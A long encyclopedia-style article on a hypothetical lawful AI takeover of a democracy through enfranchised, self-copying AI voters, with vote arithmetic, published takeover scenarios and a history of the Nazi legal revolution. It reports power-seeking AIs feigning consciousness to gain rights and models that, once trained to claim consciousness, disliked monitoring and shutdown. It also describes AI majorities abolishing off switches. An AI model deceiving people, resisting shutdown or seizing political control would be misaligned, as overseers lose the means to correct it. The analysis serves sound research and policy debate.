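# Lawful takeover of government by AI voters

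## The argument that AI voters could win control of a state

Lawful takeover of government by AI voters is a hypothetical way for AI systems to gain control of a democratic state without breaking its laws. A democracy gives each adult citizen one vote and lets the winners of an election govern. This suits human voters, who take about eighteen years to grow up and whose numbers no party can raise at will. Neither limit applies to software, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and cheaply. If a state gave AI systems the vote and counted every copy as a voter, the copies could swing an election or even outnumber the human electorate. The side they backed would then control the legislature, the budget and the armed forces. No state appears to let AI systems vote in its public elections today, so the argument assumes a change in the law.

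Much of the discussion uses "digital mind" for an AI system, or a human brain emulated in software, whose interests matter morally in their own right. An enfranchised AI is an AI system that the law allows to vote. An AI could be one without being the other, since a parliament could enfranchise a system that has no interests or refuse the vote to one that plainly has them.

### The steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

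1. Some AI systems have moral status, or the law treats them as persons.
2. For that reason the state gives them the vote.
3. Copying multiplies them, and each copy votes separately.
4. The copies vote nearly alike and, with or without human allies, elect a majority in parliament.
5. That majority makes the law, sets the budget and commands the armed forces, and officials and soldiers obey it.

Every step in the argument rests on assumptions about minds, law or how people would behave, except the conversion of votes into seats, which is mechanical.

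The case for AI moral status comes mainly from philosophers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious, and add that some theories of moral status do not require consciousness. They also propose two principles of non-discrimination: if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither the material they run on nor the way they came into existence affects their moral status. On these principles, a faithful emulation of a human brain would have the same moral status as the human. It is unsettled how far this applies to other kinds of AI, and Shulman and Bostrom stress that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

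Moral status does not automatically bring a right to vote. Children have full moral status and no vote, and most countries keep foreign residents out of national elections. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims offered "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. The argument from moral status to the vote is appealing because of the history of earlier exclusions. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They doubt that community ties would justify the privilege, since AI systems that work as administrators or personal assistants may be closer to us than strangers on the other side of the world.

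Electoral law has never had to decide whether copies of a person are separate voters. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until hardware or some other constraint stopped it, but they concede in a footnote that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person rather than a new person. If the law took that view, a million copies would share one vote and the argument would fail. Counting copies as separate voters is therefore a legal choice, and probably the most consequential assumption in the argument's five steps.

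The assumption that AI voters would form a bloc, with nearly all of them voting the same way, has some technical basis. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with "non-indexical" goals (goals that don't refer to the agent itself, such as the survival of a forest rather than its own survival) produces a population with identical motives. Copies that each cared about their own hardware and income would have reasons to quarrel, as would AI systems from rival developers. A united AI vote is therefore plausible for copies of one system but much less so for AI systems in general.

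The last step assumes obedience to the elected government, as most descriptions of elections do. Whether soldiers or automated weapons would obey a government that AI votes had put in office is a separate, open question.

### Copy or vote

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, presents the legal version of the puzzle in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo 2015), an article on how American law might absorb robots. He borrows a hypothetical from the legal scholar James Boyle, in which an AI announces that it has become self-aware and nobody can discredit the claim. In Calo's version, the AI has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the Supreme Court called procreation one of the basic civil rights. It claims the right to procreate in the only way it can, by copying itself. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress, and in time they want the vote.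 Calo thinks that giving both the right to copy and the right to participate to beings who can copy themselves indefinitely would "overwhelm our system of governance". He calls the choice between taking away one right or the other the "Copy or Vote Paradox".

Calo did not expect the case to arise. In 2015 he saw little reason to think that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and he used the example to criticize scholars who pick one tractable question about conscious machines and ignore the rest. His doubt matters less here because a parliament could enfranchise systems that fall short of human minds, or systems whose minds nobody understands, and their votes would add up in the same way. The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), which quotes Calo, describes an AI that makes 10 million versions of itself every second, each of them a possible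 voter.

An earlier online discussion of democracy among "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for human minds that run as software, considered several remedies. One contributor proposed that anyone who makes a copy should split their voting power with it, so that the total never rises. Another objected that someone with a hundred copies would be left with a hundredth of a vote and, if the same rule covered welfare, a hundredth of a guaranteed income. A third idea was to make new copies wait to vote, as children do, until they had grown apart from the original, but this met the objection that a test of divergence would be easy to cheat. Some participants feared that giving every copy full rights would force the state to license copying, and that this would create an underground of unlicensed minds.

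The best-known statement of the argument comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who write that democratic principles "would entitle prolific digital minds constituting an enormous supermajority" to political control, including control of transfer payments and property rights. This is a conditional claim about what familiar principles imply. They present it as a difficulty, alongside the similar problem that fast-multiplying digital minds would soon exhaust a universal basic income. They favour a compromise over resources that would leave both humans and digital minds well off.

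They suggest that restrictions on digital minds might be fair if we would accept them for ourselves in similar circumstances. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit births. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making the creator share a vote with the copies. The example also shows that a rich person or a company could control an AI voting bloc by paying for the copies and writing their opinions.

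In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman put the choice more bluntly: once developers can mass-produce loyal supporters for any cause, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation." They suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, partly to remove the incentive to make them. This is close to Calo's dilemma, but Calo asks which right to take away from the AI, whereas Bostrom and Shulman allow for changes to the voting system that would leave every copy with some say. Their "must" seems right if the copies are numerous and uniform and each has its own vote. If any of those conditions fails, a state could probably keep both its voting rule and its freedom to build AI systems.

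### How many votes it would take

The word "supermajority" suggests that AI voters would have to outnumber humans many times over. They would not. Let H be the number of votes that humans cast and D the number that AIs cast. A share s of the humans and a share p of the AIs back one side, which needs a share q of all votes to win. The side receives sH + pD votes and needs at least q(H + D). Moving the AI votes to one side of the inequality gives D(p − q) ≥ H(q − s), and so, as long as p is larger than q,

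D ≥ H(q − s)/(p − q).

If humans in a country cast 100 million votes, 20 per cent of them for the side in question, and 95 per cent of AIs support that side, then under a simple majority (q = 0.5) it wins if AIs cast more than 100 million × 0.3/0.45, or about 67 million, votes. AIs would then cast only about 40 per cent of all votes, and the side would win although 80 per cent of human voters opposed it. A single system would pass 67 million copies after 26 doublings.

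The result depends heavily on how united the AIs are, and on how many humans join them.

| Humans backing the side | AIs backing the side | AI votes needed | AI share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 95% | 22 million | 18% |
| 20% | 95% | 67 million | 40% |
| 0% | 95% | 111 million | 53% |
| 20% | 75% | 120 million | 55% |
| 20% | 55% | 600 million | 86% |

If AIs split as evenly as human electorates often do, the number of AI voters needed becomes enormous, and once p falls to q, no number of AI votes is enough for a side that most humans reject. But with 40 per cent human support, a cohesive AI minority of under a fifth of the electorate decides the election. It is hard to call that a takeover, since the AIs have tipped a close contest, as many human minorities do.

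Some refinements lower the figure. H and D count votes cast, and human turnout is rarely complete. If 60 per cent of registered humans vote, 100 million human votes correspond to about 167 million registered humans, and a bloc of 67 million AIs that always votes makes up only 29 per cent of all registered voters. A side may also win with less than half the vote when several parties compete. At q = 0.4, the requirement in the main example drops to 36 million AIs. Higher thresholds, such as those for constitutional change, raise it.

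In countries that elect parliament by district, where AIs register can matter more than how many of them there are. Suppose there are 100 districts with a million human votes each, and in every district one side has the support of 20 per cent of humans and 95 per cent of AIs. That side needs about 667,000 AI votes to win a district, so it can win 51 districts with 34 million, which is half the number it would need to win a national vote and about a quarter of all votes cast. If 67 million AI voters all registered in the few districts with large data centres, their side would win only those seats and lose the election. Humans register where they live, but an AI system can move from one computer to another, so a law that gave AIs the vote would have to define their address, and that definition could decide elections.

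Under the vote-splitting rule that Shulman and Bostrom mention, copying would no longer raise D, and the only way to add AI votes would be to create minds that the law recognised as new. A waiting period would delay the growth of D without stopping it.

### How this differs from a coup

In an electoral takeover, AI voters fill the offices of state, and those offices carry lawful command of the armed forces. This reverses the order of a coup, where soldiers or armed machines seize the offices and whoever commands them then claims the right to govern. The electoral route doesn't require anyone to hack a voting machine or disobey an order.

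To guard against AI-enabled coups, Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any autonomous military or security force. The supervisors could then lawfully refuse to take part in a seizure of power. After an AI electoral victory, however, the new majority could rewrite the supervision rules by ordinary statute, and an officer who refused to accept them would be breaking the law. Because the takeover would be lawful, illegality also cannot serve as the warning sign. An "electoral takeover" is a transfer of government that is lawful in form but ends the other side's real chance to govern again, and whether that has happened cannot be determined from an election result alone.

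### What would count as losing control

People who worry about this scenario often call it a "loss of control", a phrase with no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the published definitions and found that they differ on, among other things, whether humans could ever regain control.

Many definitions of loss of control concern oversight of the AI systems themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Giving AI systems the vote would alone partly meet this definition. A state that treats an AI system as a citizen can hardly let its developer rewrite or delete it at will, so humans would give up much of that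 ability before anyone voted.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also focuses on the systems, but it has a stricter definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An elected government that answers to a parliament, to courts and to the next election is not outside of anyone's control in the ordinary sense, even if many of those it answers to are AIs. The report deals mainly with active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from a passive kind that comes from over-reliance on AI. A lawful election victory fits neither description well, because humans would have handed over the power deliberately, by passing a franchise law, and the AI voters would not have needed to deceive anybody.

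Other definitions are based on influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment, in which humans become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and Bales's use of "disenfranchisement" for a future in which AI systems play the key role in deciding what happens to humanity. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control is always relative to someone and to some level of decision. This suits elections, in which one group's loss of control is normally another's gain. In the example above, the 20 per cent of humans on the winning side might have lost no control at first. The definition also sets a low bar for loss of control, since any party in opposition has lost some.

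Stix and colleagues classify events by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. They reserve "Strict" loss of control for harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. No election meets that standard by itself. They also leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature, so a peaceful and permanent AI majority has no clear place in their scheme.

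On the most useful test of who governs, humans have lost control when they can no longer direct, correct or replace what governs them and have no clear way to regain that power. The vote formula gives a rough threshold for this. With 67 million AI votes in the main example, the AI-backed side wins, but humans could still vote it out if they united. If the AIs stayed 95 per cent united and cast more than about 111 million votes, even a unanimous human electorate would lose. Humans could then return to power only if some of the AIs changed their minds or the law changed how votes were counted. A government that controlled the rules on copying AIs and registering voters could use ordinary legislation to reach that point sooner.

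## Two published scenarios in which AI voters govern

The vote formula gives the number of AI votes that would win an election, but it does not cover how AI systems would get those votes or what they would do with a majority. Two scenarios from 2025 address both questions. One follows humanoid robots from their first jobs to the point where humans are a minority of the electorate, and it ends with nearly everyone dead. In the other, digital minds want to run their own lives, and the ending depends on what those minds value.

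### Robots as friends, colleagues and voters

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the deaths. Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote its five stories for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?", and they present the stories as avoidable possibilities. The story with AI voters is the only one in which nobody sets out to kill.

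In this story language models take over business correspondence in 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, when they make up perhaps 2 per cent of the humanoid figures in big cities. People befriend them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 the public is arguing about whether robots are sentient and whether owning them is slavery. Many robots argue fervently for their own sentience because people have trained or asked them to. Neuroscientists and animal rights advocates add that neural networks process the world much as brains do. More and more jurisdictions then give certain robots legal rights on a par with humans'.

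AI systems enter politics before they have any rights, as advisers to human politicians who all but promise to rubber-stamp their advice. The economy improves. Once some countries grant AI systems individual rights, the systems run for office themselves. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to spend their earnings on charity and small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon produce and consume most of what the economy makes, and humans become an electoral minority with little power even if they vote together. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. Some humans protest violently, and the machines kill them off "as pests". Most other humans die within a few years, many from starvation.

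Critch and Tsimerman deliberately offer no remedies, because any remedy raises the political question of who should hold the power to prevent a catastrophe. But each step has weak points. The last column of the table shows whether the step requires misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those its makers intended.

| Step | What drives it | What could stop it | Misaligned AI needed? |
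| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots win moral and legal rights | Friendship, fear of repeating slavery, robots trained to plead their case | A ban on training systems to claim sentience; a test of sentience that courts trust | No |
| AI politicians take office | Better policy and fewer scandals than human rivals | Rules on who may stand; voters who reject rubber stamps | No |
| Robots work as legal persons | They outperform humans at almost every job | Limits on what AI systems may own or earn | No |
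| Humans become an electoral minority | Growing robot numbers, with a vote each | A human-only franchise; vote-splitting; a cap on the AI share | No |
| Farming ends and humans starve | Machines put the land to more profitable use | Protected farmland; guaranteed food; a human veto | At least an indifferent majority |

The story leaves little time for robots to become a majority. Suppose that robots made up 2 per cent of a whole country's humanoids at the start of 2027 and that each later had one vote. To equal the human population by 2030, they would have to multiply about fifty-fold, doubling every six or seven months, and factories would have to build all of them. Software without a body could multiply much faster, but the story's reasons for granting rights (friendship, an appealing appearance, a presence on the street) apply mainly to robots with bodies. An AI majority would probably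 come sooner if the law extended the rights won by likeable robots to programs that nobody had met.

The story gives the least detail about the step that matters most for an electoral takeover, which is robots gaining the vote. It moves from equal legal rights to a robot electorate without describing a franchise law, a court case or a campaign. A parliament that freed robots from ownership could still refuse them the vote.

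The ending has a different problem. Robots that have pledged their earnings to charity apparently never fund one that feeds people, although doing so would cost an economy of that size very little. It is also hard to see how machines could kill protesters as pests without anybody intending to kill. The catastrophe therefore requires a lawful majority of AI voters who also don't care much whether humans live.

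Indifference on that scale is plausible, since human electorates already show it towards other species. Few voters wish chickens any harm, yet factory farms slaughter over 70 billion of them for meat each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

### Digital minds that want to run their own lives

Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about digital minds, starts from what those minds want. He contrasts "willing digital servants", which are content to be property and accept being switched off, with "self-determining digital minds", which object to both and demand freedom and rights. A faithful digital copy of a human would be self-determining, because humans are. Caviola calls his account highly uncertain and speculative.

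Companies could make self-determining minds because customers want them. Some people may feel that a companion with no wishes of its own is inauthentic, and a replica of a dead parent would be unconvincing if it did not mind being owned. Other people may want to upload themselves, or may think it wrong to create beings for servitude. Self-determination could also arise unintentionally, in agents that find independence useful for reaching their goals or in servants whose preferences change over time. Only the unintended cases involve misalignment. A ban on building such minds would stop the process at this stage, but Caviola expects strong economic incentives to work against a ban.

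He then describes several ways the minds could gain rights. The most straightforward is legislation, which requires the public to see them as "moral patients" (beings whose interests matter morally) and to feel bound to respect their wish for freedom. Sceptical voters or cautious politicians could block it.

Courts could give digital minds rights without waiting for the public to agree. A judge might read existing personhood or anti-discrimination provisions as already covering certain digital minds, and one ruling could grant them due process, wage and contract rights, and access to public services all at once. Caviola thinks such a ruling would be difficult to reverse. A legislature could prevent it by restricting personhood to humans, as some US states now do.

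AI systems could also gain rights for reasons of economic convenience. States let corporations sign contracts and hold them liable for damage without supposing that corporations have feelings, and they might find it useful to treat AI systems the same way. This route probably would not give AI systems the vote. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke, from corporate persons, which the state creates and may dissolve at its discretion. Corporations ordinarily cannot vote in public elections, so an AI system with corporate status would need a further law to do so. Even recognition as a natural person would not be enough, since children are natural persons and generally cannot vote. Caviola's political scenario, like Critch and Tsimerman's, assumes that AI systems can vote and works out what follows.

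The first consequence is that AI voters could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. Caviola adds that political representation might go only to self-determining minds. Humans could then own huge numbers of capable AI servants and still lose elections, because the servants would have no vote.

Digital minds could also dominate without a majority if their psychology lay outside the human range. Caviola imagines minds more fanatically committed to an ideology than any human has been, which would make them unusually likely to found and sustain political movements. In the vote formula, such a bloc would have near-perfect unity and turnout. It would probably have most influence where few humans take part, such as in party meetings, candidate selection and local elections. Equally committed AI systems on the other side could offset its influence, as could limits on the share of a party's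 members that can be AI systems.

Caviola is less sure than Critch and Tsimerman that AI workers would prosper. If copying is cheap, competition could push a digital mind's wage down to the cost of its computing power, energy and access. An employer could undermine a union by making or hiring similar minds that don't want to join, so the robot unions of 2030 might not last long. But the copying that lowers each mind's wage also raises the group's share of the vote, so a poor majority could pass laws to raise its own income.

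Caviola writes that digital minds with political power would likely also gain control over the military, weapons and national defence. This again assumes that the armed forces would obey, but it does not assume misaligned AI. He thinks digital minds with exactly human values might still give biological humans low priority, because digital minds could live well on far fewer resources. He tentatively proposes separate jurisdictions where digital minds would govern themselves, and from which they could visit or work in human states without voting there.

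### Pretending to be conscious

Caviola points out that a power-seeking AI that isn't conscious might pretend to be, so that people would see it as a moral patient and give it rights and freedoms. Most of his scenarios depend on what people believe about these systems, whether or not the belief is true. If sincere digital minds won the vote, misaligned systems that had learned to sound like them could therefore get it too. Lobbying for the vote would also be much safer for a power-seeking system than attempting a coup.

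The idea for the pretence could come from people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people train robots to argue that they are sentient. A company that sold AI companions, or a party that expected to win the robots' votes, would have reason to do the same.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy experts, philosophers and professional forecasters, conducted in February and March 2025. The median estimate was that, ten years after the creation of the first conscious AI system, 14 per cent of AI systems designed for conversation with humans would systematically and falsely claim to have experiences. The mean estimate was 25.7 per cent. Participants suggested that misaligned systems might lie to win empathy or avoid shutdown, and that customers might demand companions that seem conscious.

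Current AI systems' claims to be conscious prove little, and a parliament could not base a franchise on them, because they change with the wording of the question. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably reported first-person experience when prompted to attend to their own cognitive activity, and almost always denied it under matched control prompts. In a Llama model, suppressing the internal features associated with deception and role-play made it claim experience more often, and strengthening them made it do so less often. That result counts against the simplest explanation, that the models are just playing a part, but it doesn't establish that they feel anything.

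Training a model to claim consciousness may also change what else it says it wants. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make such claims. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model also came to dislike monitoring of its reasoning, express sadness about shutdown, and want lasting memory, autonomy and moral consideration, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were smaller in two open-weight models, and the models that claimed consciousness stayed cooperative on practical tasks. Instructing GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences more than the training did. A developer who wanted only a more lifelike companion could therefore end up with one that asks for freedom.

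One possible defence is to examine how a system works instead of asking it whether it is conscious. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a legal paper, argues that many leading theories of consciousness can be tested against a system's architecture, which we design. It says there is a fair degree of consensus that a being with the features most of these theories look for would be conscious. Such a test would make consciousness harder to feign, but it would not keep out a system that was both conscious and misaligned.

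### Would digital minds want the vote?

Humans mostly dislike having no say in how they are governed, but an AI system need not share that feeling. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that many human rights derive from basic biological wants and needs, and that AI systems may not have the same constraints. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey likewise thought that digital minds might have no intrinsic interest in politics. If developers build only willing servants, no AI system will sincerely ask for the vote, and the campaign in both scenarios will lose its main advocates.

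Bradley and Saad reply to part of this objection in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They describe Emma, a digital mind with a cognitive makeup much like an adult human's. Emma lives under laws and economic rules that she cannot influence, and her developer prevents her from forming or expressing political views to avoid annoying customers. They count this as a possible case of wrongful disenfranchisement. On this view, Emma's silence about the vote cannot excuse the wrong, because it is part of it.

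The argument is persuasive when applied to minds like Emma's. It is weaker for systems that never had human-like interests to suppress, which may be most AI systems. But the electoral argument needs only one self-determining design, because copying could turn it into millions of voters. The objection therefore succeeds only if nobody builds such a design or the law limits its copies. An enfranchised AI also doesn't have to want anything from politics, since a willing servant could vote as its owner wished.

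### Would humans refuse?

The more obvious objection is that people would see the takeover coming. Caviola accepts that the risks of giving digital minds power are fairly easy to see and could provoke strong opposition. His survey with Saad is consistent with this. It asked what proportion of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind, would believe that digital minds should have civil rights, such as self-ownership, beyond basic protection from harm. Fifty of the 67 participants answered, giving a median of 30 per cent and a mean of 32.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23.1 points. Only about five of them (10 per cent) expected a majority of citizens to be in favour.

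Those figures come from participants who were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so the figures do not predict whether that will happen. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably over-sampled people who find digital minds plausible or important, and such people may overestimate how far the public will come to agree with them. Support for the vote might well be lower than support for civil rights as a whole. For comparison, the median for basic protection from harm was 50 per cent.

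Opinion has begun to shift, though from a low base. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that the public is increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to current technology, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found some support for legal protections for AI among AI practitioners and the public.

If 30 per cent is roughly right, a referendum on AI voting would fail badly. The danger lies in the routes that avoid a referendum. A court ruling needs no majority, and a series of small concessions, each popular or convenient when made, might never put the whole question to the voters. A governing party might also want the AI votes for itself. Suppose that only the 30 per cent of humans who favoured civil rights backed that party, along with 95 per cent of AI voters. By the vote formula, with 100 million human votes, the party would win if AIs cast about 44 million votes, or 31 per cent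 of the total. It would first have to hold office long enough to pass the franchise law against the wishes of most voters. That is a real obstacle, but governments do sometimes pass unpopular laws.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against granting such rights casually. They support considering some rights for digital beings, such as holding property, making contracts and suing for damages, but not granting as many rights as possible, since some "could make gradual or sudden kinds of takeover easier". Political rights are the clearest example. They think digital beings with moral standing should have political representation, but they see the same copying problem in a rule of "one AI instance, one vote". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that political rights could make it harder to keep AI systems safe, for example by forbidding intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests.

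Denying AI systems rights carries risks as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that digital beings with some freedom would have less incentive to deceive us or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. Caviola expects that digital minds denied rights might turn to public persuasion, economic pressure or even coercion. If they are right, a state that denied AI systems all rights in order to prevent an electoral takeover could make an unlawful one more likely. Granting them property and contract rights but not the vote might provide much of the benefit, provided that wealthy AI systems did not then buy political influence.

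Alexander and Simon note that Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark already oppose AI rights because they worry that rights would outlaw turning off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon think this worry is mistaken under US law. Suspending a system is reversible if its weights (the numbers set by training) and current state are preserved, so they compare it to quarantine or pre-trial detention, which the law permits for people.

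Their argument concerns a system's right to continue existing. Voting complicates the matter because anyone who could suspend AI voters in the week before an election could decide the result. Courts would therefore have good reason to restrict use of the off switch once AI systems could vote. An AI-backed majority could also abolish the switch by ordinary statute, and could repeal the rules on supervising the armed forces in the same way.

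## How the Nazis took power through lawful procedure, 1930–33

Jurists call it a legal revolution when a whole political order is changed through its own procedures. An AI-backed majority would bring one about if it abolished the off switch by ordinary statute and went on to remake the state in the same way. The best-known case is the Nazi rise to power in Germany, which Nazi jurists defended as lawful throughout. Much of it was lawful, and AI voters might be able to do without the unlawful parts.

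### From the putsch to the ballot box

Adolf Hitler first tried to take power by force, in an attempted coup in Munich in November 1923 that collapsed within a day. The following April a Bavarian court sentenced him to five years' detention for high treason. He was released before the end of the year, and from then on his party, the NSDAP, competed in elections. It won under 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, but in September 1930, with the Depression under way, it won 18 per cent and became the second-largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament.

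Eleven days later Hitler testified in a Leipzig court in defence of three army officers on trial for treason, who had been promoting Nazi cells in the army. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*, he asserted that his party kept within the law, but added that "heads would roll" once it came to power. People came to call this testimony the "oath of legality", according to Weimarer Republik's chronology *The Weimar Republic*.

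Hitler promised to use lawful means but made no such promise about his aims. Time's *GERMANY*, a report on the trial, says he denied planning a revolution and spoke of "an intellectual eruption of the German people by peaceful means". But Papers Past's *WAKE UP, GERMANY*, a wire story in a New Zealand newspaper archive, reports that he predicted a revolution after "another couple of elections". His promise to use lawful means may also have been conditional. JTA's *Jewish State Official Appears for Prussian Government Against Hitler Before Supreme Court* reports that in 1932 a lawyer for the state of Prussia told the Leipzig court that three Nazi leaders had publicly threatened to take power by force if Hitler lost that year's presidential election. Hitler lost, and the party went on contesting elections.

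### Chancellor without a majority

By then the Reichstag had largely stopped governing. Article 48 of the constitution allowed the president to issue emergency decrees, suspend basic rights and call in the army when public order was in danger. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's minority government came to rely on these decrees more than on laws passed by the Reichstag, according to the philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer in the legal journal JUSTICE (2021).

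In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree under Article 48 to dismiss the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia sued. The court found that Prussia had fulfilled its duties to the national government but had failed to keep public order, and it avoided ruling on whether the president's use of Article 48 was constitutional. Pauer-Studer considers it a major defect of the constitution that no body could rule on that question.

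The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, or indeed in the unfree one of March 1933.

| Election | Nazi vote | Nazi seats | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 | Free, with much street violence |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 | Free |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 | Opponents under arrest, civil liberties suspended |

After both elections in 1932, the Nazis and the Communists, who rejected the republic for opposite reasons, together held more than half the seats. They could bring down any government but would never form one together. President Paul von Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932, saying that the Nazis meant to use the power one-sidedly. He appointed him on 30 January 1933, after Papen and other conservatives persuaded him that they could contain Hitler in a coalition.

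The constitution let the president choose the chancellor, so Hitler's appointment was lawful. But his coalition held only about 42 per cent of the seats, and the Nazi vote had just fallen by four points, to a third. Hitler became chancellor because the president, on the advice of a few others, decided to appoint him.

### The Enabling Act

Hitler immediately obtained a new election. On 27 February, six days before the vote, fire destroyed the Reichstag chamber. The government blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and allowed detention without due process. Formally, this was another Article 48 decree. Pauer-Studer (2020) points out in *The Führer State* that Hitler's first measures as chancellor simply continued the existing practice of rule by decree. Police used the Fire Decree to arrest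 large numbers of Communists, while the SA, the Nazi militia, intimidated voters. Even so, the Nazis needed the 8 per cent won by their nationalist partners to reach a bare majority.

Hitler wanted a law that would let the cabinet pass laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Such a law was a constitutional amendment, so two-thirds of all deputies had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. The law, known as the Enabling Act, passed on 23 March 1933 by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. The 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were under arrest, in hiding or in exile, and two other deputies were absent.

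According to a Bundestag information sheet, the government would have had its two-thirds majority even if the Communists had taken part. This is correct, since 444 deputies voted yes and two-thirds of the full 647 was 432. The arrests still changed how much support the government needed from outside its own ranks.

| | All 647 deputies present | 538 present, as on the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes votes needed | 432 | 359 |
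| Votes of the Nazis and their partners | 340 | 340 |
| Further votes needed | 92 | 19 |

The Catholic Centre Party, which had 73 seats, could have blocked the Enabling Act alone if every deputy had been in the chamber, but 109 were missing. If all 72 Centre deputies who attended had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did, the law would still have passed by 372 to 166. If the Centre's Bavarian sister party had also voted no, the law would have fallen six votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

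The other way to block the law was a joint walkout. If the Social Democrats and the Centre had both stayed away, only 372 deputies would have been present, short of the 432 that the constitution required. But the Reichstag changed its rules that day, before the vote. The index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the official record of the Reichstag's sittings, lists a motion by the Nazi interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, and others. It allowed the exclusion of deputies who failed to take part in parliament's work, while still counting them as present. Since 538 deputies turned up, the government never needed the new rule, but anybody planning a boycott knew that it would probably fail.

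SA men stood inside and outside the hall during the debate on the Enabling Act and threatened the Social Democrats as they voted. Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's leader, had negotiated guarantees for his party and for Catholic schools, and Hitler had promised to confirm them in a letter. The letter had not arrived when Kaas spoke for the bill, and it never came. The liberal deputy Reinhold Maier complained that the bill lacked safeguards for basic rights, but his party's five members voted for it.

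Hitler's appointment, the dissolution of parliament and the calling of the election were all lawful. The Fire Decree was lawful in form, but its use against a whole party went far beyond restoring order after a fire. The detention of elected deputies is much harder to defend, because the decree did not suspend the constitution's separate protection of members of parliament from arrest. The change to the quorum rule used a standing order to get round a constitutional requirement that a standing order could not amend. The constitution did not permit armed men to threaten deputies as they voted.

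The upper house, which represented the states, approved the law unanimously that evening, but by then the national government had installed its own commissioners in several of those states. Researchers at the Bundestag conclude that the law let Hitler build his regime behind a façade of democratic legitimacy.

The new regime soon broke its founding law, the Enabling Act, which barred the cabinet from altering the two houses of parliament as institutions and left the president's rights intact. In February 1934 the cabinet abolished the upper house, and in August, when Hindenburg died, Hitler took over the presidency. The act was due to expire in 1937, but the regime extended it that year and again in 1939 and 1943, according to Brief History. The Reichstag that approved the first extension contained only Nazis and their guests, because a law of July 1933 had made the NSDAP the only legal party.

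### Schmitt on the equal chance

Before the Nazis took power, Carl Schmitt's *Legality and Legitimacy*, a short book he finished in July 1932, explained how a party could do so legally. It examined a state in which law is whatever the majority enacts by the right procedure, regardless of content. Schmitt argued that the 49 per cent should obey the 51 per cent in such a state because they might be the majority next time. Every party must therefore have an equal chance of winning power. Without that chance, he argued, the minority has no reason to obey except that it is outnumbered.

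This leaves the state with a problem that it can't solve by its own rules. A party that wins lawfully can use its majority to outlaw its rivals, which closes to them the legal route to power that it used itself. Admitting such a party to elections puts everyone's equal chance of winning power at risk, but excluding it already denies someone that chance and requires the state to say who may judge which parties deserve it.

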